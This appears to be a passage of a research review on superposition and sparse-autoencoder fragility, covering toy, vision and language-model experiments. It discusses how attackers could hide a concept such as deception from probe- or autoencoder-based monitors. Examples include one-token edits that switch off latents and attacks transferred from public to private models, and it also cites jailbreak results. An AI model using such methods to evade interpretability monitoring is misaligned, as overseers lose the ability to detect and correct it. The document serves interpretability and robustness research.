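The first term is the concept's own activation, and the sum is the interference. Each other concept contributes its activation multiplied by its overlap with concept j, where overlap is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Suppose "deception" has an overlap of 0.2 with both "legal language" and "negation". If a text contains both of these at strength 1 but no deception, its deception readout is 0.4 instead of 0.

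Interference usually stays small because concepts are sparse. Most texts involve only a few of the concepts a model can represent, so nearly every term in the interference sum is zero, and the remaining terms partly cancel because some overlaps are negative. A network can also filter out weak interference, since a negative bias followed by ReLU sets small positive readouts to zero.

Sparsity also explains why training produces overlap. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) considers a network that stores one extra concept by pointing it in the opposite direction to an existing one. If there are n independent concepts, of which E are present on average, storing the extra concept reduces average error by an amount of order E/n, roughly the chance that the concept is present. Interference adds error of order only E²/n², because it occurs only when both concepts are present. If each is present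 in 1% of inputs, both are present in one input out of 10,000. Training that minimises average error therefore favours overlap, at least for rare and independent concepts. Real concepts often occur together, which increases the error from interference.

An attacker can defeat this protection by choosing a combination of concepts that ordinary inputs never contain. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) makes the same point about mathematical guarantees for superposition. These guarantees average over sets of active concepts drawn independently of the directions that store them, so they don't apply when an adversary chooses the concepts based on those directions.

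### How much an attacker gains from overlap

The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result, and it ignores ReLU and bias. Suppose a network spreads 100 concept directions of length one evenly over 20 dimensions, so that W Wᵀ is 5 times the identity matrix (100/20 = 5). If an attacker changes the concept list by δ, the readout of concept j changes by

Σ_i (v_j · v_i) δ_i

With an even spread, the squares of the 100 overlaps in this sum add up to 5. Concept j's overlap with itself contributes 1, which leaves 4 for the other 99 concepts. A typical overlap is therefore √(4/99), or about 0.20.

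Suppose first that the attacker may choose any change whose total length is at most ε. The most effective change is proportional to the overlaps and moves the readout by √5 · ε, or about 2.2ε. In a network without overlap, a change of this length would move the readout by at most ε.

The gain can be much larger if the limit applies to each concept separately. When every concept can move by up to ε, the readout can move by up to ε times the sum of the absolute overlaps. If all 99 overlaps had the same size, this sum would be 1 + 99 × 0.20, or about 21. Uneven overlaps reduce it, to as little as 5 if the directions form 20 groups of five and those within each group lie along the same line.

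In the equal case, changing each of the other 99 concepts by 0.05 can shift the readout by about 1, as much as if concept j were fully present. If the other concepts start at zero and cannot be negative, the attacker can use only those with positive overlap, which roughly halves the effect.

All of this gain comes from the map between input and activation. An attacker who could edit the activation directly would gain nothing from overlap, because a score w · h changes by at most the length of w times the length of the change in h, however many other concepts the layer stores. In the example, W can turn a change of length ε in the concept list into a change of length √5 · ε in the activation. An experiment that measures only how a linear readout responds to changes in the activation therefore can't detect the effect of overlap. In a language model, the relevant map is every layer below the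 readout, and the calculation doesn't establish how much replacing a few tokens can change many concepts at once.

Refitting the probe would not help in this example either. Any linear readout w that responds at full strength to concept j must satisfy w · v_j = 1, so its length is at least 1. Its sensitivity to changes in the concept list is √5 times its length, so no such readout is less sensitive than v_j, which already has the minimum length. A non-linear readout might filter out some of the interference, which is one reason to try to repair sparse autoencoders.

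### Experiments that control the overlap

In toy networks, researchers know every concept and can vary how much the concepts overlap. Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks by changing inputs by up to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of concepts stored per dimension. More training data might not help, since superposition would remain the best strategy for sparse concepts even with unlimited data. But the researchers hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because other theories explain such examples without superposition.

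Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether changing superposition changes adversarial vulnerability, and vice versa, in networks that compressed 100 concepts into 20 units. They first trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity. Sparser concepts led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, except for a dip where the networks stored concepts in opposite pairs. They don't explain the dip, but a plausible reason is that each concept in such a pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has few sources of interference to combine.

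They then trained networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, which reduced both vulnerability and superposition. Average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary networks as in the robust ones. This experiment is a useful check on the first, which varied the sparsity and so also changed the data used to test the attack. The robust networks were often less vulnerable than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the directions probably matters as well as their number.

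Stevinson and colleagues built a classification task in which they could calculate the correct answer after any change. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. A linear encoder W_e compresses the inputs into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and the network then scores class c by the dot product of the activation with a direction w_c. Their first proposition gives the change δ of fixed length that best raises class k's score relative to class j's:

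δ ∝ W_eᵀ (w_k − w_j)

The change δ shifts the difference between the two scores by δ · W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j). For a δ of fixed length, this shift is largest when δ is parallel to W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j). The best attack therefore changes evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with w_k − w_j, including classes unrelated to j or k.

PGD attacks closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with about 0 for random directions. This is weaker evidence for superposition than it appears, because in a linear network W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j) is the gradient of the difference between the scores of classes k and j. A gradient attack should therefore find it whether or not the directions overlap.

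The comparison with uncompressed networks is more convincing. A network with as many dimensions as classes stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer. When Stevinson and colleagues kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, accuracy under attack fell steadily. When they forced one class direction to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

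Every number in these inputs is genuine evidence for its class, so the inputs contain none of the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. Superposition alone is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable. It isn't necessary, because the made-up classifier in the previous section was fragile even though its two measurements did not share a direction.

Overlap may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues proved that if one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, both have the same best attack. They then varied the correlations in the training data and tested whether attacks made for one network also worked on another trained from different random weights.

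| Correlations between inputs in the training data | Attacks that also worked on the other network |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Between pairs of classes | 33% |
| Among all neighbouring classes, arranged in a circle | 98% |

Stronger correlations left fewer good ways to arrange the directions, so separately trained networks arranged them similarly. If language models trained on similar text also arrange their concepts similarly, someone could develop an attack on a probe using a public model and try it on a private one. The experiment makes this plausible, but it used small linear networks and did not test any probes.

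### Evidence from image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the final class scores. An attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". To test whether overlap explains such side effects, they compared how far each attack pushed towards the uninvolved classes with the amount predicted from the class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

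Those figures are averages over successful attacks, so attacks on CIFAR-10 still worked when overlap at the last layer explained little of their structure. Something else must have contributed, possibly overlap in earlier layers. The two-dimensional network was also atypical, with an accuracy of 58.7% on clean images compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one.

A network without a narrow layer can behave as if it had one. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Training choices can therefore increase interference, but the predicted pattern was faint with the weakest penalty.

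Most large models must represent many more things than they have dimensions. The image classifier ResNet-18 chooses among 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions, and Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096. Some overlap is unavoidable when a layer has fewer dimensions than things to represent. However, *The Ball and the Box* cautions that having more features than dimensions does not show that a layer computes in superposition, because several mechanisms are compatible with a narrow layer.

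Outside toy networks, researchers don't have a list of the true concepts, so they need an indirect measure of superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 classifiers that had been trained against adversarial attacks of different strengths. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, because an autoencoder has more concepts to recover when more of them share the same space. They could not think of another explanation for the lower error.

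Gorton and Lewis also counted active latents. At the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 latents on average, PGD images 351 and FGSM images 128. The interference view predicts a rise, because an attack that pushes many overlapping concepts should activate many latents. But FGSM produced almost no rise, and PGD images might have activated more latents because they were unlike the autoencoder's training images. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real classifier, so there they tested only the effect of robustness on superposition.

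A second measure gives a more mixed picture. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculated each latent's share p_i of the total activation and then an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

F is 50 if 50 latents are equally active, and close to 1 if one latent accounts for nearly all the activity. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. In toy networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the known weights.

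In experiments by Bereska and colleagues, adversarial training sometimes increased the number of effective features, F. This number as much as doubled in networks that had to separate only two classes, and fell by up to 60% with ten classes. Wider networks tended to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the deep layers gained up to four times as many. They conclude that robustness reduces superposition only when a task is hard relative to the network's capacity.

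The two groups' results may be compatible. Gorton and Lewis used the 1,000-class ImageNet task, which is much harder for a ResNet-18 than CIFAR-10, so Bereska and colleagues' account would predict a reduction there. F could also increase while interference becomes less harmful, if the network adds concepts but arranges them better. But if superposition can rise as vulnerability falls, the total amount of superposition is a poor guide to how easily an attacker can exploit it.

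### A test in a language model

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, extended the question to text with GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. He continued training two copies on the same billion tokens, one normally (the standard copy) and one under an attack that moved the vectors representing the tokens (the robust copy). After this training, the attack raised prediction loss by 0.362 in the robust copy and by 1.642 in the standard copy. Both copies chose the right name over 99% of the time in a test that asks who received something in a sentence about two people.

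Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the robust model's activations slightly better, with an average squared error of 1.129 compared with 1.160 for the standard model, a difference of 2.65% that was consistent across three training runs per model. With rescaled activations, the difference was about 12% in one run. At the relevant positions in the name test, 1,196 latents were active in the robust model and 1,612 in the standard one.

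These figures fit the idea that robust models have less superposition. But Elimadi separately found that variation in the activations became concentrated in fewer directions as robustness increased, which could make activations easier to reconstruct even if concepts overlapped just as much. This may be the kind of alternative explanation that Gorton and Lewis could not think of. In the vision transformers, interference was stronger where variation was concentrated in fewer directions. Reconstruction error alone isn't enough to tell which of these effects occurs in GPT-2.

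The test also provides little evidence about attacks on readouts. Elimadi's attack moved token vectors by small amounts, which an edit to a text generally cannot do. He measured next-token prediction loss under attack, not whether the readout of any particular concept stayed the same.

### The mislabelled images and the interpretability of robust models

Superposition can explain the best evidence for non-robust features, the experiment in which a classifier trained only on mislabelled, perturbed images learned to recognise ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis propose that the perturbations contain faint combinations of useful features. Suppose an attack makes a network classify a dog as a cat. It slightly increases the activation of many concepts that overlap with the "cat" direction, perhaps including whiskers and pointed ears. Each trace is too weak for a person to notice, but a new classifier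 can learn from them if it is trained on enough images labelled "cat". The same concepts are present at full strength in photographs of real cats, so the classifier recognises those too.

On this view, whiskers are a good feature, and they are fragile because of how the first network stored them. The same feature could be robust in a network that stored it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision. This fits the evidence from Springer and colleagues that many supposedly alien patterns are related to visible parts of objects.

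Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it works only if enough of the concepts that overlap with a class also accompany it in ordinary images. Some of the concepts that an attack disturbs have little to do with the new label. For example, the attack that turned a truck into a car also raised "ship", and a classifier that learned to associate traces of ships with cars would do worse on clean images. Stevinson and colleagues give some reason to expect enough overlap of the right kind, since they found that similar classes, such as cats and dogs, had directions closer together.

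Both views can also explain why adversarially trained image models tend to have features that people find easier to interpret. In Ilyas and colleagues' view, this training discourages patterns that people do not use. Elhage and colleagues suggested instead that a network becomes robust by losing superposition, so each neuron represents fewer unrelated concepts. They expected such a network to perform worse because it stores fewer concepts. In the GPT-2 experiment, the robust model did perform worse on a second task, choosing a year later than one in the prompt. Its score fell from 0.671 to 0.442 on a scale where 0 means no preference for the right years.

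Elimadi (2026) argues in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that the two explanations could describe the same process. He gave toy networks 30 strong concepts and 70 weak ones, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly those 70, even at levels of sparsity where ordinary training kept all 100. With fewer concepts to store, the networks had less superposition.

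The design makes this result almost inevitable. When concepts are absent from 90% of inputs, an average input contains about three strong concepts with values near 5.7, so its length is roughly 10 and the attack's limit is about 1. The weak concepts never exceed 0.2, so the attack can change them by several times their maximum value and make them impossible to recover, whether or not they share directions with other concepts. The experiment shows that dropping concepts reduces superposition, but not that real models drop non-robust features for the same reason.

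Adversarial training sometimes adds features, which is a problem for the idea that robust models are easier to interpret simply because they store less. Bereska and colleagues suggest that such models may replace uninterpretable shortcuts with richer features closer to those people use, or that interpretability may improve only where the number of features falls. They did not measure interpretability, so their experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities.

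A model with fewer active latents also doesn't necessarily have a simpler mechanism. In the GPT-2 test, Elimadi looked for the smallest set of connections between each model's components that reproduced its preference for the right name. To recover 70% of that preference, the robust model needed about 1,000 connections and the standard model 512. To recover 95%, the robust model needed 2,000 and the standard model 16,000. An auditor would therefore find the robust model easier to analyse only if the explanation had to be nearly complete.

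### What interference would look like in a probe

Superposition can explain why an attack changes a probe's readout without changing the model's answer. A linear probe's score includes interference from every concept whose direction overlaps with the probe's. The model's later layers can use biases and ReLU-like functions to filter out some of this interference before it affects the answer. The answer may also depend on directions that the attack hardly changed. A deception probe can therefore give a high score even though the model's representation of deception has not changed and the model is not acting on it.

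A researcher could test this explanation by taking an edit that flips a probe's prediction and dividing the change in the probe's score into contributions from different concepts. If interference is responsible, the probed concept's own contribution should stay nearly constant while many small contributions from other concepts add up, and removing those small contributions should restore the original score. If one large contribution accounts for the flip, the probe more likely depends on a particular word or pattern. The test is hard to run because it requires a reliable list of the model's concepts and their directions. At present, that list would probably have to come from a sparse autoencoder, whose own latents may change under the same edit.

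## The view that the reading tool is at fault and can be repaired

A language model may represent a concept consistently even when a sparse autoencoder captures it poorly. If so, researchers could reduce the fragility by changing how they train or read the autoencoder, without altering the model.

The way researchers train autoencoders makes such misreporting plausible. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, write the usual loss as

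L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a constant λ, and it favours explanations that use few latents. (TopK autoencoders fix the number of active latents instead.) Neither term compares the latents of two similar activations. Two sentences with the same meaning can therefore get quite different latents without penalty, provided the autoencoder reconstructs both activations well.

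### How a cut-off magnifies a slight shift

With ReLU, a latent whose score falls towards zero fades out gradually. JumpReLU, another common choice for φ, has a threshold θ for each latent, learned in training:

z = s if s > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here s is the latent's linear score. If θ is 0.8, a score of 0.81 gives a value of 0.81, but a score of 0.79 gives 0. TopK cuts off just as abruptly at the k-th highest score.

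Suppose a TopK autoencoder with k = 4 has six latents with scores near or above the cut-off. An edit lowers two of the scores by 0.03 and raises two others by 0.03.

| Latent | Score before | Score after | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0 |
| E | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
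| F | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |

E and F have replaced C and D, so the concept overlap ratio is 0.5. The list of scores has moved by a distance of 0.06, about 2% of its length, but the list of values has moved by 1.83, about 30 times as far. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.895 for every latent would have made the same replacement, while a threshold of 0.5 would have kept all six latents active. The damage therefore depends on how many scores lie close to the cut-off.

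If the autoencoder reconstructs both activations accurately, the two reconstructions must be close, so C and D together must contribute nearly the same vector as E and F. The swap may then be between near-duplicates, although their labels could differ. But many autoencoders are not that accurate. One that Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B, with about 20 active latents per token, accounted for only 54% of the variation in the activations.

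An auditor can lessen the problem without retraining anything by recording each latent's score as well as whether it is active. In the example, the scores of C and D barely changed. This should help with accidental edits, but an attacker can still search for an edit that moves a score much further.

### Guarantees for sparse encoders

The distance from a score to its cut-off also gives a mathematical guarantee. Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, studied layers that apply ReLU to linear scores, as a ReLU autoencoder's encoder does. They proved that an inactive unit stays inactive if the change δ in the layer's input satisfies

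‖δ‖ ≤ |w · h + b| / ‖w‖

The proof is short. A change of length ‖δ‖ can raise the score by at most ‖w‖ ‖δ‖, so a smaller change than this cannot bring a negative score above zero. The same reasoning covers active latents and other cut-offs. For JumpReLU, the safe distance is |w · h + b − θ| / ‖w‖. For TopK, an active latent i stays ahead of an inactive latent j as long as

‖δ‖ < (s_i − s_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖

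If the weight vectors in the example have length one and are at right angles, a change of about 0.007 in the activation is enough for E to overtake D. Overtaking A would take a change of at least 0.78.

These distances apply to changes in the activation, but an attacker edits the text. Muthukumar and Sulam extend their result to several layers by dividing the safe distance at each layer by the maximum factor by which the layers below can enlarge a perturbation. This works for small numerical changes to an input, but replacing a token changes the input abruptly, with no comparable limit on the size of the change.

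The distances are still useful for diagnosis. If an edit switches off a latent that was very close to its cut-off, and the activation hardly moved, the cut-off is the likely cause. If the latent was far above its cut-off, the activation must have moved a long way, and a gentler cut-off might not have helped.

A different kind of encoder comes with a stronger guarantee. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, analysed an encoder that solves a small optimisation problem for each input x:

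z(x) = the z that minimises ½ ‖x − Dz‖² + λ ‖z‖₁

D is the dictionary. At the solution, each active entry of the dictionary has a dot product of size exactly λ with the reconstruction error, and each inactive entry has one no larger than λ. The shortfall below λ shows how far an inactive entry is from becoming active. The encoder gap τ is a shortfall that all but s of the entries reach. If τ is more than twice the largest permitted perturbation ν, then

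‖z(x) − z(x + δ)‖ ≤ ν / √(1 − η)

for every perturbation δ no longer than ν. The constant η measures how far any s dictionary entries are from being at right angles. If η is 0.36, the code moves at most 1.25 times as far as the perturbation limit, whereas the TopK values in the example moved 30 times as far as the scores.

A larger λ widens the gap but makes the code describe the input less well, and the guarantee never covers a perturbation larger than λ/2. Sulam and colleagues tested their results on artificial data and small images. One of their dictionaries had 120 entries in 100 dimensions, whereas the Llama autoencoders that Ronge and colleagues examined have about 32,000 latents for 4,096 dimensions. With so many overlapping entries, η could reach 1, which would make the bound useless. The usual autoencoder also computes its latents in a single step instead of solving the optimisation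 problem, so the result does not apply to it directly.

### Feature absorption and masked training

A better cut-off can't correct a dictionary that divides concepts badly. In feature absorption, a latent for a specific concept activates in place of a latent for a more general one on some inputs. Narayanaswamy and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S, which may miss the short ones because another latent covers them.

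The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "short word" along two directions at right angles, each with strength 1 for the word "sun". Two separate latents reconstruct the activation perfectly and incur a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between the directions also reconstructs it perfectly, but its value is √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. If the two properties often occur together, training can favour the combined latent. The "starts with S" latent then stays at zero for "sun", even though the activation contains that direction at full strength.

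Absorption could make a readout fragile under paraphrase. If a latent for financial fraud has absorbed part of a latent for deception, the deception latent might be inactive in a passage that uses the word "fraud" and active after someone replaces that word with "dishonest dealing". The model could represent deception equally strongly in both versions, and a linear probe along the right direction would show this.

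Narayanaswamy and colleagues tried to reduce absorption by disrupting patterns of words that occur together. They expected this to make it harder for one latent to rely on two concepts appearing together. During training, they gave each token a 0.3 probability of being replaced with "...", ran the altered text through the language model and trained the autoencoder on the resulting activations. The loss stayed the same.

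They tested the method on Gemma-2-2B and on Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, training each autoencoder on 500 million tokens. In the abstract, they claim improvements "across SAE architectures", but their experiments use only one, MatryoshkaBatchTopK. This architecture trains nested dictionaries of increasing size so that the smallest has to learn broad concepts, and its designers already intended it to reduce absorption. In the table below, higher scores are better, and each cell gives the result without masking, then with it. The probing score measures how well classifiers that use only a few latents perform on a range of tasks.

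| Active latents per token | Absorption, Pythia | Absorption, Gemma | Probing, Pythia | Probing, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1 → 88.5 | 90.8 → 94.6 | 73.5 → 75.6 | 74.5 → 74.2 |
| 40 | 91.6 → 93.5 | 97.4 → 98.8 | 75.1 → 77.1 | 73.3 → 77.3 |
| 80 | 94.7 → 96.4 | 99.0 → 97.3 | 78.7 → 77.7 | 74.7 → 74.2 |
| 160 | 97.4 → 98.0 | 99.2 → 99.0 | 79.6 → 79.6 | 75.7 → 75.4 |

Masking reduced absorption most clearly when few latents were active. On Gemma, absorption got slightly worse at the two highest settings, and probing got worse at three of the four. The scores don't include any measure of variation between training runs, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance.

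The researchers also tested probes on eight datasets that differed from the probes' training data, using autoencoders with 20 active latents. Masking raised the average AUC by 1.48% for Pythia and 2.4% for Gemma. Probes trained directly on the models' activations still did better, so the autoencoders continued to lose or scatter useful information.

None of these tests involved adversarial perturbations. Random masking resembles the random noise in the experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, where training on noise gave almost no protection against a deliberately chosen attack. Masking also does not supply the missing stability term, because the loss never compares the latents of a masked text with those of the original. A more direct repair would penalise differences between the latents of two paraphrases. The penalty would have to be designed carefully, because an autoencoder that produced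 the same latents for every text would satisfy it perfectly.

### Concepts that no single latent covers

Some concepts may not fit a single latent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle, such as years, temperatures, colours and days of the week. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for such a concept lie along a curve or curved surface, which the paper calls a manifold. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the typical position for "Wednesday" to that for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, so the model appears to use the curve.

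Ideally, a small fixed group of latents would describe the whole curve, with their values varying smoothly along it. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder, including TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka versions, and found that all of them instead spread each curve over many partly redundant latents, most of which responded to only part of it. On the curve for calendar years, some latents followed the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others followed the decade.

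A small shift along a curve can therefore move an activation from one latent's stretch to another's. Someone watching only the first latent would think the concept had disappeared, even though the model's representation had changed smoothly. Different training runs may also divide the same curve differently but equally well, so a single latent need not correspond to any natural unit in the model.

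This suggests reading groups of latents together. To find the groups, Bhalla and colleagues estimated how strongly each pair of latents tends to be active together, or to exclude each other, after allowing for all the others. The method recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They describe grouping after training as a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the groups. Their main experiments map where latents are active and do not test whether a group's readout survives a paraphrase or an attack. A group's readout should at least be less sensitive to one member becoming active in place of another.

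### When an adjective switches off the noun's latents

Reading many latents together doesn't guarantee stability either. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether the latents for a noun survive when someone adds a compatible adjective. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect "yellow" to add latents while those for "shovel" remain. The researchers built 200 sequences by placing up to five adjectives before a noun in the sentence "This is a …". They then measured the share of the noun's original latents that had switched off:

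R = (latents active before but not after) / (latents active before)

They counted only latents at the noun itself. The share switched off was typically between 20% and 60%, and it rose with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the network. In deeper layers, one adjective switched off about half of them.

TopK autoencoders cannot fully pass this test, since a new latent can become active only if another switches off. But Bolik and colleagues found broadly similar losses with JumpReLU and ReLU autoencoders, which have no such limit, so these forced swaps are not the main cause. Matryoshka autoencoders, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed the same trends, so absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause either.

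To test for interference, they added random combinations of latent directions to the activation for the plain noun. In Gemma models, adding positive amounts of these directions switched off about the same share of latents as real adjectives did in some layers, mainly early and middle ones. But the losses from real adjectives grew with depth, so interference explains only part of them.

When the researchers applied the same autoencoder to earlier layers of Gemma 3 270M, they found that about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active earlier. At the layer where these latents disappeared, about 80% had scores near zero at the noun, and few had strongly negative scores. In Mistral 7B, by contrast, almost all such scores were strongly negative, and GPT-2 Small showed no clear pattern.

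For JumpReLU, "near zero" covers every score from −θ to θ, so a latent that had fallen well below its threshold would count the same as one that had narrowly missed it. Scores in this range show that the model's activations did not point strongly against these latents' directions, but they don't establish that the concept was still present at full strength.

The model's representation of the noun may also change for good reason. "Shovel" follows an article in one sentence and an adjective in the other, and some latents may track that difference. The first adjective caused the largest loss and later ones smaller losses, which fits this explanation. The overall share counts grammatical latents the same as latents about shovels, so it does not measure how much of the noun's meaning disappeared.

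The same researchers also ran a toy experiment that complicates the case against the tool. They built artificial activations by adding known directions and trained ReLU autoencoders on them. When the dictionary was wide enough, the latents for two combined concepts closely matched those for each concept alone, with overlap scores mostly between 0.8 and 1. Autoencoders can therefore preserve latents when concepts combine by simple addition. Their failure to do so in language models may mean that concepts do not combine so simply there. However, the toy directions were nearly at right angles to each other, which made the task easier.

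The experiment shows that an inactive latent is poor evidence that a concept is absent. An auditor should at least check earlier layers and related latents before concluding that it is. The experiment does not measure adversarial fragility, because the adjectives add meaning and nobody chose them to cause damage.

### Why robust answers do not imply robust latents

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) tested optimised jailbreaks, which are inputs built to make a model give harmful answers. Replacing one layer's activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction lowered the jailbreaks' median success rate across six models from 55% to 19%. This result concerns the models' answers and does not show that the latents had become stable.

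The later layers receive only the reconstruction ĥ, and different sets of latents can produce nearly the same ĥ. If C and D in the earlier example contribute the same vector as E and F, the swap changes half of the active latents but not the model's answer. The attacks were also searches for inputs that would produce harmful answers. An attacker who wants to hide a concept from a monitor would instead search for inputs that switch off a particular latent, and the lower success rate does not measure how hard that would be.

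## Do sparse-autoencoder latents change while the text keeps its meaning?

To hide a concept from a monitor, an attacker needs a text that keeps the original meaning but activates different latents. *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) describes the most direct search for such texts so far. The researchers posted it in May 2025 and published a revised version in March 2026 as *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*.

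### Two searches for a mismatch

Li and colleagues start from an ideal. They suppose that every text has a true list of concepts, each present to some degree, and that a good autoencoder's latents would match this list closely. The match can fail in two ways. Texts with nearly the same concepts may activate very different latents, and texts with very different concepts may activate nearly the same ones. Nobody has the true list, so the researchers count token edits instead and turn each failure into a search:

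maximise d_z(x, x′) subject to d_x(x, x′) ≤ ε

minimise d_z(x, x′) subject to d_x(x, x′) ≥ δ

Here d_x is the edit distance between two texts, and d_z is the distance between their latents. The limits ε and δ set what counts as a small edit and what counts as an unrelated text.

For the second search, Li and colleagues pick an unrelated text x₂ and look for a small edit to x₁ that makes its latents resemble those of x₂. If the two texts are 20 edits apart and the attack changes one token, the edited text is still at least 19 edits away from x₂. They call this search equivalent to the original problem, but it is narrower because it considers only texts close to x₁. Any success still shows that very different texts can have similar latents.

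An untargeted attack only has to move the latents away from those of the original text, while a targeted attack has to move them towards those of x₂. Either kind can work at the population level, on the most active latents together, or at the individual level, by switching one chosen latent on or off. In each case, a gradient-guided search picks one token, which either replaces a token in the text or is added at the end.

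At the population level, the measure is the concept overlap ratio:

overlap = (number of latents among the k most active for both texts) / k

Suppose that k = 5 and that a sentence about Moroccan mosques most strongly activates latents for architecture, religion, history, travel and research. After an edit, the top five are architecture, research, software, algorithms and aircraft. Two of the original five remain, so the overlap with the original is 0.4. Suppose also that the top five for an unrelated sentence about self-driving cars are software, algorithms, sensors, traffic and research. The edit raises the overlap with that sentence from 0.2 to 0.6.

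The ratio doesn't measure how active each latent is. Losing the strongest latent counts the same as losing the fifth strongest, and a latent whose value falls by 90% counts as unchanged if it stays in the top five.

### What one token can do

Li and colleagues attacked Google's Gemma2-2B and Gemma2-9B and Meta's Llama3-8B. They used 200 pairs of unrelated texts and four datasets: sentences about art and science, news headlines, fragments of film reviews, and harmful requests.

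Untargeted attacks reduced the overlap with the original text's top latents from 100% to roughly 20–30%. In the first version of the study, unrelated texts had an average overlap of 31.3% in one dataset and 33.4% in another. Changing one token can therefore alter a text's top latents about as much as replacing the text with an unrelated one. Targeted attacks nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. In one example, the overlap between a headline about a retailer's sales and one about a runner rose from 27.1% to 61.3%.

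The search could manipulate over 60% of the selected latents individually, and it could switch off about 90%. It could not switch on the latents that were least active on the original text. Li and colleagues attribute this to dead latents, which no input can activate.

The success rate depends heavily on how the researchers select the latents. The first version gives these ranges for Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B on two datasets:

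| Latents selected | Aim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Least active on the original text | Switch on | 0% |
| Most active on the original text | Switch off | 22.9–34.3% |
| Inactive on the original, most active on the unrelated text | Switch on | 55.9–64.0% |
| Active on the original, least active on the unrelated text | Switch off | 82.3–95.4% |

The high rates come from latents that the researchers already knew could reach the desired state, because the unrelated text had put them there. By contrast, the search switched off only about a quarter to a third of the latents that were most active on the original text. Li and colleagues suggest that some of these latents are active on almost everything, like the "climate change" latent described earlier. Such a latent is hard to switch off, but its activity also reveals little about the text. An auditor would choose a latent for its concept,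 and neither success rate shows how often an attack on a latent chosen this way would work.

A successful attack could move a latent a long way. In one example, adding the fragment "uxley" to the end of a film review, with every word of the review still there, moved a latent from 16th most active to 11,918th, so it did not just slip below a cut-off. In the first version, overlap fell to between 10.9% and 22.2% in Llama, whose autoencoder used TopK, and to between 14.5% and 26.4% in Gemma, whose autoencoder used JumpReLU. JumpReLU has no fixed number of active latents, so the forced swaps of TopK autoencoders do not explain the overall damage.

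### Synonyms, single latents and whole sets

Some of this change would occur without an attacker. When Li and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, overlap with the original fell to 66–73%, a loss of around 30 points, compared with 70 to 80 for an attack. But the synonyms didn't flip any of the individual latents they selected.

About three in ten of the top latents changed while no selected latent did, probably because the researchers tested only the five strongest or five weakest latents. If 30 of a text's 100 active latents drop out, the five strongest may well be unaffected. The weakest latents are uninformative in this test, since even a deliberate search could not switch them on. The synonym test therefore suggests that the strongest latents tolerate small changes in wording, but it does not measure the flip rate for the many latents in between.

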